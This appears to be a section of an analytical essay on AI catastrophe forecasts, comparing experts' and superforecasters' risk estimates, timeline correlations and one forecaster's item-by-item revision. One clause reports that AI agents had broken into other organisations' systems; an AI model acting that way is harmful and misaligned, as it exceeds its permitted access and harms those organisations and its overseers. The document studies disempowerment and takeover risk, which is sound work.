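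People who expected AI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation between date and risk was only −0.25. Differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (0.25² ≈ 0.06). With 59 people, a correlation this weak could be due to chance.

A single survey also can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Someone who now expects AGI in 2030 and puts the risk at 40% may already have put it at 40% when they expected AGI in 2050. To find out, the organisers would need to ask the same people again.

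Self-selection among attendees of such a conference could hide a stronger relationship. People who expect AGI to be both distant and safe rarely make AI safety their career, and those who expect it to be distant but work on safety anyway probably think it is very dangerous. Late dates may therefore go with high risk estimates more often among attendees than among AI researchers in general.

Who is surveyed affects the level of the estimates even more, and can matter more than several years of AI progress. These 59 people gave an average risk estimate of 34%. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average was 50.5% on a question adapted from one AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023.

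The leaders also disagreed about what they were forecasting. One did not count it as disempowerment if humanity's considered preferences still had a major influence on the future. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Carlsmith's Catastrophe premise separates whether disempowerment would be bad from whether it happens, which a single number for "extinction or disempowerment" does not do.

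### One forecaster's revision, item by item

The August 2026 forum post describes in unusual detail how its author came to raise their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe from 3.38% in 2025 to 17.42% a year later. The author called the new estimate a response to new evidence, but added that most of the increase came from a change of method.

Both estimates began with an "inside view", based only on the author's own assessment of the arguments. The author listed eleven claims, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that alignment is solvable, any one of which would mean that humanity is safe. Multiplying the probabilities that each claim is false gave a risk of 37.5% in 2025 and 42.2% in 2026. Shorter timelines added little to the estimate because the author had already expected rapid progress. Other changes partly cancelled out. AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems,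 which made the author doubt that intelligence brings moral goodness, but the response to those incidents made the author more hopeful that people could stop a misaligned system in time.

In 2025 the author had then cut the inside view by more than a factor of ten, for three reasons. Earlier predictions of the end of the world had been wrong, superforecasters gave much lower estimates, and AI developers and government officials, who presumably knew the most, did not seem alarmed. By 2026 the author had dropped the first and third reasons. Most earlier prophets of doom were not leading experts in the field they were warning about, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a statement in July asking the US government to help control the pace of development. The author kept the superforecasters' 0.88% for 2050 and gave it a weight of 60%, so the new estimate was

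0.60 × 0.88% + 0.40 × 42.22% = 17.4%

If the author had kept the 2025 discounts and changed only the inside view, the estimate would have risen from 3.4% to about 4%. Changing only the method would have raised it to 15.5%. So the new inside view accounts for at most about two points of the 14-percentage-point increase.

The result depends heavily on the 60% weight, which the author admitted was largely arbitrary. A weight of 80% would give 9.1%, and a weight of 40% would give 25.7%. The two averaged estimates are also for different events. The author's inside view was the chance of doom, while the superforecasters estimated the chance that AI kills at least 10% of humanity.

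AI progress did influence the method, though. The author reported trusting superforecasters less partly because they had badly underestimated what AI would be able to do. News about capabilities can therefore raise a risk estimate by making people with low estimates seem less reliable, even if nobody changes their view of alignment or disempowerment.

### General pessimism or cause and effect

Someone who expects AI soon and also expects it to go badly might hold both beliefs because of a general tendency to pessimism. The same tendency could lead them to believe that AGI will improve suddenly, that alignment is very hard and that governments will fail, without having examined any of these claims closely. The beliefs would then seem to confirm one another, even though they all came from the same pessimism. People who notice that all their answers point the same way should ask whether they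 would still hold each one after considering it separately.

Kokotajlo sympathised with this warning but thought that timelines, the speed of progress and the probability of catastrophe should be strongly correlated, and was surprised that the correlations weren't stronger. Short timelines and rapid progress both leave less time to prepare, which raises the risk of catastrophe, and AGI that is hard to build will probably arrive later and more gradually. Forecasters could therefore link these views without being pessimistic in general. But gradual progress can also make AGI arrive sooner, because weaker AI systems have time to speed up research.

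Another participant in the discussion listed beliefs that these links don't explain, including that warning shots will produce no improvement at all, that somebody will build AGI despite a serious effort to prevent it, and that specialised AI hardly matters. Kokotajlo agreed that these beliefs should be only mildly correlated with timelines, and proposed measuring the actual correlation. A strong correlation would suggest general pessimism.

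Nobody seems to have tested exactly this, but the 2022 tournament provides related evidence. Participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pandemics and nuclear war. An early date for AGI gives little reason to expect natural pandemics to be worse, so this looks like a general tendency to give higher estimates. The tendency could be a matter of mood, but some people may believe that civilisation is fragile, which would make every threat more dangerous, and others may just be more willing to write down large numbers.

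Other evidence suggests that pessimism is not the main link between timelines and risk. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, confidence in the first premise was almost unrelated to conditional risk, though a general pessimist would have given high numbers for both. The 2026 superforecasters give earlier dates than the experts but are more optimistic, with 70% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts. When the experts imagined rapid progress, the median share of all catastrophic risk this century that they attributed to AI rose from about 30% to 67%, whereas general pessimism would have raised their estimates of other risks as well.

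### Whether missed capability forecasts should reduce trust in low risk estimates

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI's chances at the International Mathematical Olympiad by more than the AI experts did, and they also gave much lower estimates of AI risk. They were also less accurate than the experts in Todd's comparison of more recent forecasts. One could conclude that the experts, who better understood where AI was heading, also better understand the danger. A habit of expecting slow change could lead forecasters to underestimate both AI progress and AI risk, and it would be especially misleading about a catastrophe with no precedent.

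But experts and superforecasters were equally accurate overall on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants who were best at predicting what others would say also gave lower risk estimates. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because superforecasters are a small community whose members may know one another's opinions.

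Superforecasters' underestimates of AI capabilities are strong evidence that they gave AGI too low a probability in 2022, but timelines are only part of the risk estimate. When those superforecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median risk of extinction by 2100 was still 1%. Fully correcting their timelines would therefore have raised their risk estimate about fourfold. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. A fourfold correction would raise the sceptics' figure to about 0.5%, which leaves most of the disagreement between the groups.

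By 2026 superforecasters had largely stopped expecting slow AI progress. They now expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do, and they expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability in 2028, two years before the experts' median. Their estimate of the risk of catastrophe is still much lower than the experts', so it no longer depends on that expectation. Someone who thinks the estimate is too low needs evidence about how AI systems behave or how people respond when those systems fail, and a missed forecast about a mathematics contest provides very little such evidence.
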